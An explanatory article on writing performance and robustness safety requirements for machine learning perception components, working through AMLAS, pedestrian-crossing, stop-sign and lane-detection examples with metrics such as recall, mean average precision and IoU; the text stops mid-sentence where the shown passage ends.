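# Performance and robustness in safety requirements for machine learning models

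## What performance and robustness requirements are

A safety requirement specifies what a system, or part of it, must do to keep the risk of a named hazard acceptable. For a machine learning (ML) model, a program that learns its behaviour from examples rather than from hand-written rules, safety engineers commonly write two kinds of requirement. A performance requirement sets a threshold on a quantitative measure of the model's output. For example, a pedestrian detector might have to locate each person to within 50 cm of their true position. A robustness requirement names the changes in input or equipment under which the model must still perform as required, such as fog, a flooded road or a scratched camera lens.

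*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method, developed at the University of York, for arguing that an ML component is safe enough to use. The method makes both performance and robustness requirements compulsory. The examples come mostly from cars and medical scans, where a model interprets an image and a person or another part of the system acts on the result.

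### Training data and test data

In supervised learning, the branch of machine learning that AMLAS mainly addresses, developers start with pairs of an input, such as a camera image, and a label that gives the right answer for it, such as a box around each pedestrian. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs on these inputs come close to the labels. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that a single high-definition video frame amounts to more than six million numbers. Even an enormous collection of images covers only a tiny part of what a camera might see.

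Developers want a model to generalise, meaning that it gives right answers on inputs that were not in the training data. To measure this, they hold back some labelled data. Picardi, Paterson and colleagues describe three data sets in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*. The developers train the model on the training set and check their progress on the internal test set. A separate assurance team assembles a verification set, seeking out rare and awkward cases, and keeps it from the developers until the model is final. Otherwise the developers could tune the model to the verification set, deliberately or not.

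A test score is evidence of how a model will perform on future inputs only to the extent that those inputs resemble the test data. If developers train and test a model on summer images and it is then used in winter, its inputs have changed. This is usually called distribution shift, and a robustness requirement is largely an attempt to specify in advance which shifts a model must withstand.

### From the hazard to the model

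The safety work starts with the whole system. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) considers a self-driving car, called Ego, approaching a pedestrian crossing. The requirement on the vehicle, which would apply equally to a car with no ML, is that "Ego shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing."

They then look at the car's architecture, in which a camera sends 30 images a second to an object detection component, and work out what that component must do for the car to stop in time. It must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 m away. This requirement still does not assume that the component uses ML. Only the last step produces a requirement that a model developer can train and test for. In the AMLAS version of the example, the boxes that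 the model draws must be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole pedestrian. Gauerhof and colleagues had put the same limit on the labels in the data, which suggests that the last step takes a lot of judgement.

A requirement on the component does not apply unchanged to the model. The model is the trained function that maps inputs to outputs, and the component is the model with its pre- and post-processing, as built into a system. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) analyses the difference for an aircraft that warns its pilots when it taxis towards a No Entry sign. A neural network checks each camera image for the sign. Post-processing collects the results from 12 images and confirms a sign once enough of them contain a detection. The component can therefore still confirm a sign that the network misses in some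 images. The number of misses it can tolerate depends on the confirmation threshold the designers set.

Requirements also depend on the system's operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of conditions it will work in, such as road type, weather and speed. Ego's ODD is UK roads in daylight and variable weather. The pedestrian detector therefore doesn't have to work at night, but something else must stop the car from driving itself then.

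The requirements and the evidence that the model meets them go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. AMLAS divides the claim that the model satisfies its safety requirements into a claim about performance and a claim about robustness. Every requirement under either claim needs its own verification evidence, so a requirement that nobody can test leaves part of the argument unsupported.

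### Measures of performance

The usual measures for a yes-or-no detector all come from four counts. Suppose a pedestrian detector processes 1,000 test images, 50 of which contain a pedestrian.

| | Pedestrian in the image | No pedestrian in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Detector reports a pedestrian | 45 true positives | 15 false positives |
| Detector reports none | 5 false negatives | 935 true negatives |

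Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is (45 + 935) / 1,000, or 98%. Precision, the share of the detector's reports that are right, is 45 / 60, or 75%. Recall, the share of images with a pedestrian in which the detector reports one, is 45 / 50, or 90%. A false negative could mean that the car does not stop for a pedestrian, and a false positive could mean that it brakes unnecessarily with another car close behind.

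Accuracy is a poor measure of performance when the target is rare. A detector that never reported anyone would be right on the 950 empty images, giving it an accuracy of 95% and a recall of zero. One example requirement in AMLAS is that the component identify any person in a defined area "with an accuracy of at least 0.93". If accuracy has its textbook meaning there, and people are as rare as in the table, this detector would meet the requirement. Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. Hawkins and colleagues themselves note that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph matters less than misreading it as 70 mph, and they warn against relying on any single measure.

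For a model that outputs a quantity, such as a distance, a common measure is mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the outputs and the true values. Squaring gives large errors more weight. Four position errors of 20 cm give a mean squared error of 0.04 m², while three errors of 10 cm and one of 50 cm, which also average 20 cm, give 0.07 m². It is easy to forget that the units are squared. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) caps the mean squared error of a lane detector at 0.66 m, which is a length. The cap is presumably on the square root, since 0.66 m is also the paper's limit on the error in the car's sideways position.

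### The distinction in AMLAS

The wording is older than AMLAS. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) surveyed ways of producing evidence that ML is safe enough to use, and listed the properties that a trained model should have. "Performant" concerned quantitative metrics, such as classification accuracy and mean squared error. "Robust" meant that the model performs well when the inputs during use differ from the training data. The paper illustrated environmental uncertainty with flooded roads and system variability with sensor failure, and both examples are still used. It also listed "reusable" and "interpretable", but Picardi and colleagues set "reusable" aside as less relevant to safety.

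Hawkins and colleagues adopted both definitions and both examples in 2021, but made the desirable properties mandatory. Under AMLAS, the safety requirements for a model "shall always include requirements for performance and robustness". They also narrowed robustness to inputs that are "different but similar to those present in the training data". Some limit is necessary because no developer can promise good results on arbitrary inputs. But the definition includes no measure of similarity, and the flooded road is a difficult case for it because camera images of a flooded street may have little in common with those of a dry one.

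In *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, Campbell (2026) reported that the robotaxi company paused its service there in November 2026 after several cars caused traffic jams on flooded streets that they could not navigate. The models may have recognised the water correctly, since a car that recognises a flood ought to stop. A requirement about floods therefore also has to cover what the car does after it stops.

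Paterson and colleagues keep the "different but similar" clause in their 2025 restatement and define performance and robustness more precisely. A performance requirement sets a threshold for a mathematical quantity, which the model must meet or exceed in operation. Robustness requirements list the features of the environment that affect the output, with a range for each. Their stop-sign detector must reach a mean average precision of 0.90 (a score that combines precision, recall and location accuracy) and maintain it across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage.

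In their lane-detection study, Shahbeigi and colleagues refer to the ODD where AMLAS refers to the training data. They define performance as how well the model must behave under expected conditions, and robustness as whether it stays safe as conditions vary across the ODD. The two versions can classify the same condition differently, for example fog that is within the ODD and common in the training data, and engineers disagree about such borderline cases.

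### The pedestrian crossing requirements

Gauerhof and colleagues wrote both kinds for Ego's object detection component a year before AMLAS appeared. In slightly shortened form:

| Kind | Label | What the component must do |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | RQ1 | At 50 m from the crossing, identify pedestrians on or close to it, in their correct position |
| Performance | RQ1.1 | Miss an object in no more than 1 in 5 video frames |
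| Performance | RQ1.2 | Place each pedestrian within 50 cm of their actual position |
| Robustness | RQ2 | Perform as required in all situations that Ego may encounter within its ODD |
| Robustness | RQ3 | Perform as required despite defined component failures within the system |

Each performance figure has a reason, though the reason does not always justify the exact number. For RQ1, Gauerhof and colleagues take 50 m as roughly the distance that Ego needs to stop comfortably from 60 km/h on a damp road, and they assume that comfortable braking sheds about 20 km/h each second. At that rate, Ego stops in 3 s at an average of 30 km/h, so it covers only 25 m. The remaining 25 m, which Ego travels in 1.5 s at 60 km/h, has to cover both the safety margin and any delay before the brakes act. This may be a sensible allowance, but they do not present it as one. The figure also depends heavily on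 the braking assumption. At a gentler 3 m/s², braking alone would take about 46 m, so anyone reusing the 50 m would need to recalculate it.

RQ1.1 allows missed frames because the car's computing power is limited and the next component in the chain ignores changes that last a single frame. At 30 frames a second, five frames take a sixth of a second, and a car at 60 km/h moves less than 3 m in that time. RQ1.2 is based on a judgement that 50 cm leaves pedestrians enough room.

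The robustness requirements, RQ2 and RQ3, contain no numbers. Their phrase "perform as required" refers to the figures in RQ1 and its refinements, so they only specify the conditions under which those figures must hold. RQ2 applies only within the ODD, because outside it the car switches to a fail-safe or manual mode. RQ3 covers failures that engineers have defined beforehand, such as a scratched lens. Unanticipated failures are left to the safety case for the whole vehicle.

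This brevity caused a problem when Gauerhof and colleagues tried to check a detector they had trained on JAAD, a public collection of driving videos. The images came from only five locations. They included snow and rain but no fog, although fog was part of the ODD, and none showed the effects of a sensor fault. Gauerhof and colleagues could not say whether the model met RQ2 or RQ3.

### What an average hides

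A model can meet a performance requirement and still fail badly in one condition. Suppose a detector must be right on at least 93% of test images, 5% of which are foggy and the rest clear. If it is right on 98% of the clear images and 60% of the foggy ones, its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60% = 96.1%, so it passes. It would still pass if it were wrong on every foggy image, because the clear images alone contribute 93.1 percentage points.

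Pai gives the general form. A trained model that no longer learns is deterministic: the same image always produces the same answer. Its failures therefore belong to particular inputs and do not strike at random, as the failure of a worn part might. The probability of failure is

Pr(failure) = Σ 1_f(x) · Pr(x), summed over all inputs x,

where 1_f(x) is 1 if the model gets input x wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and Pr(x) is how often x turns up. Training settles the first factor, but the second depends on where and when people use the system. Move the same detector to a coast where 30% of images are foggy, and its accuracy drops to 86.6%, below the threshold, with no change to the model.

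The crossing detector had the same problem with pedestrians who appeared small in the image. Gauerhof and colleagues scored it by log-average miss rate, the share of pedestrians it missed, averaged over settings that allow more or fewer false alarms. The rate was 29% for all pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall, but 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. This matters for RQ1, which is about seeing people from a distance, because distant people tend to appear small.

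In the fog example, an engineer can fix the problem by scoring the foggy images as a separate slice of the test data and requiring 93% on that slice too. The detector scores 60% there, so it fails. The engineer can state this in a separate robustness requirement or include fog in the performance requirement. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) proposes the second option.

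## Deciding which conditions count as performance and which as robustness

Whichever option the engineer takes, someone has to decide whether fog is one of the ordinary conditions in which the model must reach its threshold, or a departure from them that needs a stated range and its own tests. The AMLAS definition compares the condition with the training data, while the ODD definition from the lane-detection study compares it with the expected conditions, so the two can give opposite answers.

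### The training data or the ODD

In the lane-detection study, Shahbeigi and colleagues first derive performance thresholds for one partial operational domain (POD), a defined subset of the ODD. In their illustration, this first POD has sunny weather. They then add PODs with other conditions, such as rain, until the PODs together cover the ODD. The model must meet the same thresholds in each added POD. Rain therefore counts as a robustness condition, however many rainy images the training set contains.

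Suppose developers add thousands of foggy images to the detector's training set. Fog then no longer differs from the training data, so it is no longer a robustness condition under the AMLAS definition, but it still is under the ODD definition because it remains a departure from clear weather. The detector may well do better in fog after this, but the hazard is the same, and so is the need to show that the car stops for people in fog.

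Drawing the line by training data also fits poorly with the order of work in AMLAS. Engineers write the safety requirements in the second stage and collect data in the third, so they may have no training set to compare a condition with. The requirements then determine which data they collect. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a component that should be robust to changing light levels, for which developers should gather images in sunlight, under cloud, by headlight on rural roads and under urban street lighting. None of these light levels is then new to the model, so under a literal reading of the definition, the requirement that led developers to collect the images would no longer count as a robustness requirement. Hawkins and colleagues can hardly have intended this.

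The ODD is a better basis than the training data for separating performance conditions from robustness conditions, at least for someone writing requirements. It exists before the data do and doesn't change when developers retrain the model. Buyers can also use it for a model whose training data they have never seen. However, someone has to choose which conditions in the ODD are expected. An operator in Bergen might start from rain and one in Phoenix from sun, so they would sort the same ODD differently. This does little harm as long as both test every condition in it. The training data still help to predict where a model will fail, so conditions in the ODD but scarce in the training set deserve extra testing.

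### Robustness as a relation

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, give a definition that doesn't depend on either line. They argue that nothing is simply robust. Something stays stable while something else changes, and a claim of robustness has four parts:

| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What must stay stable | Share of images the detector gets right |
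| Modifier | What changes | Fog density |
| Domain | Which changes the claim covers | Visibility from 1,000 m down to 100 m |
| Tolerance | How far the target may move | 5 percentage points |

In symbols, the target T is robust to the modifier M if

d(T, T | do(M) = m) ≤ α, for every m in the domain D,

where α is the tolerance and d is the distance between the target's initial value and its value once someone sets the modifier to m. The fog detector is right on 98% of clear images and 60% of foggy ones, a distance of 38 points, so it fails by a wide margin.

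The "do" notation comes from the study of cause and effect. It means changing the fog deliberately rather than comparing existing clear and foggy images. If the clear images come from motorways and the foggy ones from villages, the difference in setting may cause a lower score on the foggy images.

The words "for every m" separate robustness from average performance. In Pai's formula for the probability of failure, a rare input adds little to the total. Freiesleben and Grote count all states in the domain equally, so a single bad state, however rare, makes the claim of robustness false.

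The definition needs amending for safety purposes because it measures only change. A detector that was right on 60% of both clear and foggy images would be perfectly robust but useless. Freiesleben and Grote accept this, and say that robustness is worth analysing only in a model that already does well under training conditions. Conversely, a detector that scored 99.5% in clear weather and 94% in fog would exceed the 5-point tolerance, although it beats the required 93% in both. A safety requirement should therefore set a minimum that the target must reach in every condition, because the hazard relates to that minimum rather than to the size of the drop. A limit on the drop can still be a useful warning sign.

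The domain also needs limits. Hornischer (2025), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves that the common shorthand for robustness, giving the same answer whenever the input changes only slightly, can be satisfied only by a model that never changes its answer if "slightly" means a fixed distance. Take an image with a pedestrian and one without, and suppose that a series of realistic images leads from one to the other in steps smaller than that distance. The model must give the same answer on each pair of neighbours, and therefore on the first and last images. Hornischer considers letting the distance vary with the input, which he finds too weak, and a probabilistic version, which he finds more promising. A requirement writer can avoid much of the problem by naming changes that do not alter the right answer. Fog, for example, does not remove the pedestrian, but the domain should end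 before the fog is dense enough to hide the pedestrian from any camera.

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) reduces the scheme to "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". The paper is about European law, which requires high-risk AI systems to be robust without defining robustness. What must stay stable depends on which errors do harm. A filter that picks videos for children needs high precision, because losing some harmless videos is better than showing a harmful one. A shop looking for thieves may prefer high recall and accept false alarms.

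What a model must withstand depends on its use, its data and its design. Tamponi and colleagues compare two image classifiers for detecting disease. One group tested a classifier for kidney cancer in tissue slides against six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. Another trained a tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both groups compared the same score before and after the change, but their tests had almost nothing else in common. The tuberculosis test also changed what the model had to detect. The Chinese images were labelled for confirmed tuberculosis and the American ones for features associated with it, so a lower score on the American images could come from the patients or from the labels.

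### Questions for sorting a condition

These definitions lead to four questions, which a requirement writer can ask in order.

1. Is the condition inside the model's ODD? If it is outside, neither kind of requirement fits, and another part of the system must deal with it.
2. Does the statement say how good the output must be, or when it must be that good? "Within 50 cm" says how good, so it belongs in a performance requirement. "In fog" says when, and needs the next question.
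3. Could good results elsewhere make up for bad results in this condition? Small differences between one clear afternoon and the next can average out, so they can stay in the general test data for the performance requirement. If failures in the condition could cause the hazard by themselves, as in fog, it needs a robustness requirement.
4. For a robustness requirement, what must hold, what changes, over what range, and what is the lowest acceptable result?

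The third question requires the most judgement. Answering it also makes the choice of a starting POD less arbitrary, because the starting conditions are those in which an average is good enough.

### Borderline cases

Testing a model on new data from the same source as its training data counts as testing performance. If a hospital trains a model on some of its X-rays and tests it on others from the same scanners and similar patients, a good score shows that the model generalises. Freiesleben and Grote treat this kind of generalisation as necessary but not sufficient for robustness, since nothing in the environment has changed. Such a test can also hide a fault. In one of their examples, a COVID-19 detector relies on notes that clinicians have written on the X-rays. New images from the same clinic would also have notes, so the score would stay high until someone used the model where nobody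 writes on the images.

This doesn't conflict with the well-known theorem, proved in *Robustness and Generalization* (2010), that a learning algorithm generalises if and only if it is "weakly robust". In the theorem, the term describes the training procedure and means roughly that the average error on test samples stays close to the average error on training samples. It doesn't refer to how a model handles conditions such as fog or failing cameras.

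"Reliable" is a riskier word in a requirement, because specialists disagree about what it covers. Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, confine reliability to normal operation and define robustness as maintaining the same level of correctness under specified faults or conditions. By these definitions, a detector that works all day in clear weather is reliable, and it is robust to fog if it works equally well in fog. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, use the word more broadly, to include the problem of models that are accurate under training conditions but fail in the real world. A supplier who promises a "reliable" model could mean either, so the buyer should ask for a performance threshold and the range of conditions in which the model will meet it.

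The third question suggests a robustness requirement for patient subgroups, with the same floor for each group, because success with one group can't make up for failure with another. This applies even though men and women are both expected patients, which would otherwise suggest a performance requirement. Hawkins and colleagues likewise list ethnic differences between patients among the variations that a robustness requirement might cover. They also cite a model for detecting acute kidney failure whose training data was 93.6% male. On test data with that mix, a model that was right about every man and wrong about every woman would have an accuracy of 93.6%. A floor for each group also helps when the mix of patients changes. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the groups' accuracies, so if every group meets the floor, overall accuracy will meet it at a hospital with a different mix too,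 provided that the model does as well within each group as before.

A rare object inside the ODD may call for either a robustness requirement or a new performance requirement. A person in a wheelchair is a pedestrian, so a detector that finds other pedestrians must find this one too. That calls for a robustness requirement, like the AMLAS example of identifying people whatever their pose. A pedestrian detector has no performance on horses to maintain, so if the hazard analysis shows that the car must avoid loose horses, the writer needs a new performance requirement with its own recall. In both cases, the writer must name the object explicitly. Hawkins and colleagues observe that people often treat the data as if they were the requirements, which works badly for events that the data hardly contain. A written list will also have gaps. For example, the camera faults that Shahbeigi and colleagues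 use to derive robustness requirements do not yet include reflections that make ghost objects appear in the image.

Deliberate attacks belong under robustness if they could lead to a hazard. An attacker looks for the worst input, so how often that input occurs in ordinary traffic is a poor measure of the risk. For example, a sticker on a stop sign can make a model classify it as a speed limit sign, and a requirement could cover stickers up to a stated size. The requirement should name the attack and its strength, because defences tend to work only against certain attacks and may lower ordinary performance, as Freiesleben and Grote report. Shahbeigi and colleagues list malicious attacks among camera faults, alongside windscreen distortion and power supply, but give them only two states, present and absent, which is too coarse to test.

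Security covers much more than the model's response to an altered image, including who can access the camera feed or tamper with the training data. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), lists information security requirements separately from safety requirements. Hawkins and colleagues include a security requirement among the ML safety requirements only if it affects how safety-critical the model's output is. The sticker meets this condition, but theft of the model's code usually would not, unless it helped someone attack the car.

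Slow drift after deployment is a robustness matter only when engineers can say in advance how far it will go. For a degrading lens or aging electronics, a requirement can state the worst condition in which the model must still work. Other drift has no such limit. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model that predicts COVID-19 from symptoms recorded in 2020. By the end of 2022, the virus had mutated and a dry cough and loss of smell were less typical of it, so a model that kept giving its old answers would have been stable but increasingly inaccurate. A model can also cause drift itself, for instance if patients who distrust algorithms avoid a hospital that uses one to decide whom to treat first. For open-ended drift, the requirement's writer should keep the performance threshold and require the operator to retest the model against it at set intervals. EASA also expects developers to have methods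 for detecting and handling drift.

The model needs neither performance nor robustness requirements for inputs outside the ODD. In Pai's approach, pre-processing or the system's architecture must keep those inputs from reaching the ML component. The difficulty is knowing which ODD applies, because the ML component's can differ from the whole system's. EASA allows the ML part of an aircraft system to have a narrower range of conditions than the system around it, such as stricter weather limits, and in exceptional cases a wider range if that improves the model. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) also warns that limits set for a whole system do not always match the limits in the data that matter to a model. Dense fog could therefore be inside a car's ODD but outside its pedestrian detector's. The detector then needs no robustness requirement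 for dense fog, but the car still has to drive in it, so the engineers must use something else, such as radar, to detect pedestrians there.

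## Writing performance requirements

A writer can derive a performance requirement from a hazard in seven steps.

1. Name the hazard and what the system must do to avoid it.
2. Find out which errors in the model's output contribute to the hazard.
3. Choose metrics that measure those errors.
4. Set a threshold for each metric, working down from the risk that the system requirement allows.
5. State the window of inputs that the threshold covers, such as one video frame, 12 images in a row or a whole approach to a junction.
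6. State how confident the test results must make an assessor that the model meets the threshold. This largely decides how much test data the developers need.
7. Check that the system would meet its own requirement with any model that meets this one.

Detailed methods for these steps are scarce. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) surveys the literature and finds that AMLAS states what developers must demonstrate, but not how to write the requirements. Paterson and colleagues list precise metrics for ML safety requirements among the open questions. The last step causes the most trouble in the published examples.

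### Errors that differ in danger

A car that misreads a 40 mph sign as 70 mph may speed up to 70, where its braking distance is about three times as long. If it reads the sign as 30 mph, it slows down, which mostly inconveniences the drivers behind. Suppose two classifiers each misread 20 out of 1,000 images of 40 mph signs, one always as 30 and the other always as 70. Both are 98% accurate, so no accuracy threshold can separate them. A requirement can separate them by setting a different maximum for each kind of error. For example, the model may read a sign as a higher speed limit in at most 1 image in 1,000, and as a lower speed limit in at most 20.

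The danger also depends on the situation. On a busy motorway, a car that reads a 70 sign as 30 might brake hard in front of fast traffic. Shahbeigi and Hawkins similarly note that missing a speed limit sign is riskier on a busy highway than on an empty one.

Position errors of the same size can also differ in how dangerous they are. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, compare two predicted boxes for a truck ahead that are equally inaccurate by the usual measures. One places the truck too far away, so the car may brake too late. In simulated driving, detectors' collision rates had a correlation of 0.70 with mean average precision and 0.93 with a score that also rewards boxes for covering the whole object and not placing it too far away.

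Many errors endanger nobody. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) graded the objects that several detectors missed in a public set of driving recordings by how much braking each object would have required. On this measure, 70% to 84% of the missed objects were rated safe. The remaining share still overstates the danger, because roughly 90% of the missed cars in the critical group were outside the recording vehicle's path.

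Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, build this distinction into the metric. They start from a scenario that could end in a crash, such as waiting to turn left across traffic, and work out which sequences of errors would make the car turn when it shouldn't. The risk of a crash is then a product of three factors:

Pr(crash) = Pr(scenario) × Pr(error sequence, given the scenario) × Pr(crash, given both)

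Suppose the car is allowed to crash in this way on at most 1 drive in 10 million, and 1 drive in 100 includes such a turn. If every dangerous sequence led to a crash, the model could produce one in at most 1 turn in 100,000. If only half did, the limit would be 1 in 50,000. A writer who doesn't know what fraction of dangerous sequences lead to a crash can assume they all do, which is safe but makes the model's target stricter. The metric for the model counts only errors that belong to a dangerous sequence, such as missing a vehicle within 20 m.

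Simulation can help to identify which errors make accidents more likely. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) reports 18,356 simulations of cars crossing a junction without traffic lights, with the car's perception distorted in about half of them. Missed objects, blind regions, phantom objects, delays and errors of angle all raised the odds of a collision. A steady drift in position brought the car closer to other vehicles but did not significantly raise the odds of a collision. These results apply to one scenario and one driving controller, so each project has to run its own simulations.

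One metric is rarely enough because several kinds of error matter. A detector that reports a pedestrian in every image has perfect recall, but it would keep a car stopped even on an empty road. Hawkins and colleagues therefore expect the writer to set a trade-off between false positives and false negatives.

### The stop-sign requirements

Paterson and colleagues work through most of the steps in setting a performance requirement for a car that must obey stop signs. If the car misses a sign, it may enter a junction at speed. They suggest first deciding how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver, and then considering how many signs the car will meet in that distance. They give no figures, but if one miss were acceptable and the car met 50 signs, it could miss 2% of them.

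The target for each frame then depends on the frame rate and on how many detections the car's decision component needs before it accepts a sign. The detection distance depends on the car's speed and on its braking in bad road conditions. The analysis leads to three requirements on the component, slightly shortened here:

| Label | What the component must do | Hazard if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| SR1 | Detect any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of frames where a sign is within 80 m | The car doesn't stop |
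| SR2 | Report a stop sign where there is none with a probability below 1% in each frame | The car stops unexpectedly and another runs into it |
| SR3 | Place stop signs within 1.2 m of their true position | The car obeys a sign meant for another road |

At 30 frames a second, the 1% limit in SR2 permits about 18 false detections a minute. The car is safe only if the decision component discards nearly all of them.

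For the model itself, Paterson and colleagues combine all three into one requirement, MLR1, which sets a minimum mean average precision of 0.90 for detecting a stop sign.

### Intersection over union and mean average precision

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a confidence score. Testers compare each box with the labelled box using intersection over union (IoU), the area both boxes cover divided by the area at least one of them covers. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. A box that is the right size but a third of its width too far to the left has an IoU of 0.5, because the overlap is two thirds of a box and the total area is four thirds. Testers commonly count a box as a true positive if its IoU exceeds 0.5 and its label is right.

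They then rank the boxes by confidence and recalculate precision and recall after each one. Suppose the test images contain four stop signs and the detector draws four boxes:

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | 100% | 25% |
| 0.90 | Yes | 100% | 50% |
| 0.80 | No | 67% | 50% |
| 0.70 | Yes | 75% | 75% |

Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual convention, which assigns each level of recall the best precision that the detector achieves at that level or any higher one. Here, precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75, and zero beyond that because the detector never finds the fourth sign. The average precision is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.69.

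Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of average precision over all object classes, so for stop signs alone the two are the same. Some evaluations also average over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The threshold can change the score greatly, and MLR1 doesn't specify one.

IoU may also be the wrong measure for the next component. Zouzou and colleagues study a landing system that crops a camera image to the runway and then looks for the runway's corners. A predicted box with a high IoU can still cut off a corner, which makes the estimate of the aircraft's position less accurate. They therefore also require the predicted box to contain the entire labelled box.

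### Testing MLR1 against SR1, SR2 and SR3

Suppose a detector makes no false detections but finds the sign in only 90% of the frames that contain one. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.90 and zero beyond that, so its average precision is 0.90. (A common shortcut, which averages the precision at 11 evenly spaced levels of recall, gives 10/11, or 0.91.) The detector meets MLR1, but it misses the sign in 10% of those frames, twice as many as SR1 allows.

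Raising the threshold to 0.95 would only partly solve this. Average precision can't exceed the highest recall that a detector reaches, so a score of 0.95 guarantees a recall of at least 95% at some confidence setting. But that setting might produce too many false detections for the car to use. Average precision combines results from all settings, while the car runs at only one. For this reason, *Zephyron* (2026), a design for a solar-assisted mobile robot, distinguishes average precision from precision and recall at the operating setting.

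Precision is also a poor substitute for SR2, because it depends on how many of the test frames contain a sign. For example, a detector might find 95% of signs and report a sign in 1% of empty frames. If half of 10,000 test frames contain a sign, it makes 4,750 correct detections and 50 false ones, so its precision is 99%. If only 100 of the frames contain a sign, it makes 95 correct detections and 99 false ones, and its precision falls to 49%, even though its false detection rate in empty frames is still 1%.

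The problem for SR3 is estimating distance. A centred box with half the correct area has an IoU of 0.5. With such a box, a car that judged distance by the sign's apparent width would place a sign 80 m away at about 113 m. Paterson and colleagues recognise that MLR1 needs justifying here, and propose to show that any box with too low an IoU also breaks the 1.2 m limit. The safety argument depends on the converse, that any box which breaks the limit has too low an IoU and so counts as an error.

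It would be safer to give the developers three thresholds, all measured at the confidence setting the car will use: recall within 80 m, the rate of false detections in empty frames, and position error in metres. Mean average precision is still useful for comparing models during development. For choosing between candidate models, Paterson and colleagues suggest plotting results for SR1 against results for SR2.

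### The lane-detection requirements

Shahbeigi and colleagues show more of the arithmetic in their lane-detection study. A car 1.8 m wide drives at 31 m/s (about 70 mph) in a lane 3.7 m wide, which leaves 0.95 m on each side when the car is centred. The system must keep the car within a safe area with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour. From this, they derive a requirement on perception: the estimate of the car's sideways position may be off by more than 0.66 m for at most 143 frames in a row, and the probability of breaking this limit must not exceed 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. When the camera loses the markings, the software may extrapolate from earlier detections for up to 0.94 s. They equate this with 94 frames, which implies 100 frames per second. At that rate, 143 frames last 1.43 s, during which the car travels 44 m.

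They propose a template for requirements on an ML component. The right-hand column fills it in with their figures:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Context, a part of the ODD | On a motorway in sunny weather, |
| Condition | when lane markings are visible, |
| Metric | the error in sideways position |
| Relation and acceptance criterion | shall not exceed 0.66 m |
| Input number | for more than 143 consecutive frames, |
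| Probability of failure | with a probability of failure of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Confidence | (left to later work) |

The template is useful because an empty row shows the writer what is missing. The input number is easy to forget, and without it nobody can tell whether one bad frame breaks the requirement. The last row, confidence, needs a clearer definition. Shahbeigi and colleagues describe it both as how much of the time the condition must hold, such as always or at least 90% of the time, and as a reflection of uncertainty. A model that works 90% of the time is very different from one that an assessor is 90% sure will always work.

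The resulting requirements for the model are an accuracy of at least 0.889, a recall above 0.910, a precision above 0.995 and the limit on mean squared error.

### Checking the lane-detection figures

Shahbeigi and colleagues derive the accuracy figure from a limit on long runs of errors. They assume that an error in one frame makes an error in the next more likely, and model this by multiplying the failure rate by 1.05 each frame. The cumulative failure probability over 143 frames must stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. They conclude that the initial failure rate must be below 0.027, which corresponds to an accuracy of at least 0.973.

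On a plain reading, this doesn't follow. A rate of 0.027 that grows by 5% a frame reaches about 28 by the last frame, and no probability can exceed 1. Keeping even the last frame's rate below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ would require an initial rate below 6 × 10⁻¹³. The figure of 0.027 does come out if one multiplies all 143 rates together, as if to find the probability that every frame fails:

P × 1.05P × 1.05²P × … × 1.05¹⁴²P < 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

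With P at 0.027, however, the factors exceed 1 from the 76th frame onwards. If they are capped at 1, as probabilities must be, the same calculation allows an initial failure rate of about 0.24. The allowed rate therefore depends almost entirely on how one interprets the model of error growth.

Shahbeigi and colleagues then relax the accuracy from 0.973 to 0.889, citing other safeguards in the architecture and the results of offline validation. This raises the permitted error rate from 2.7% to 11.1%, and they give no figures for the safeguards or the results. The paper is short and leaves the full derivations to later work, so the missing steps may exist. Until they appear, nobody should reuse the thresholds. A reviewer of a derivation like this should ask:

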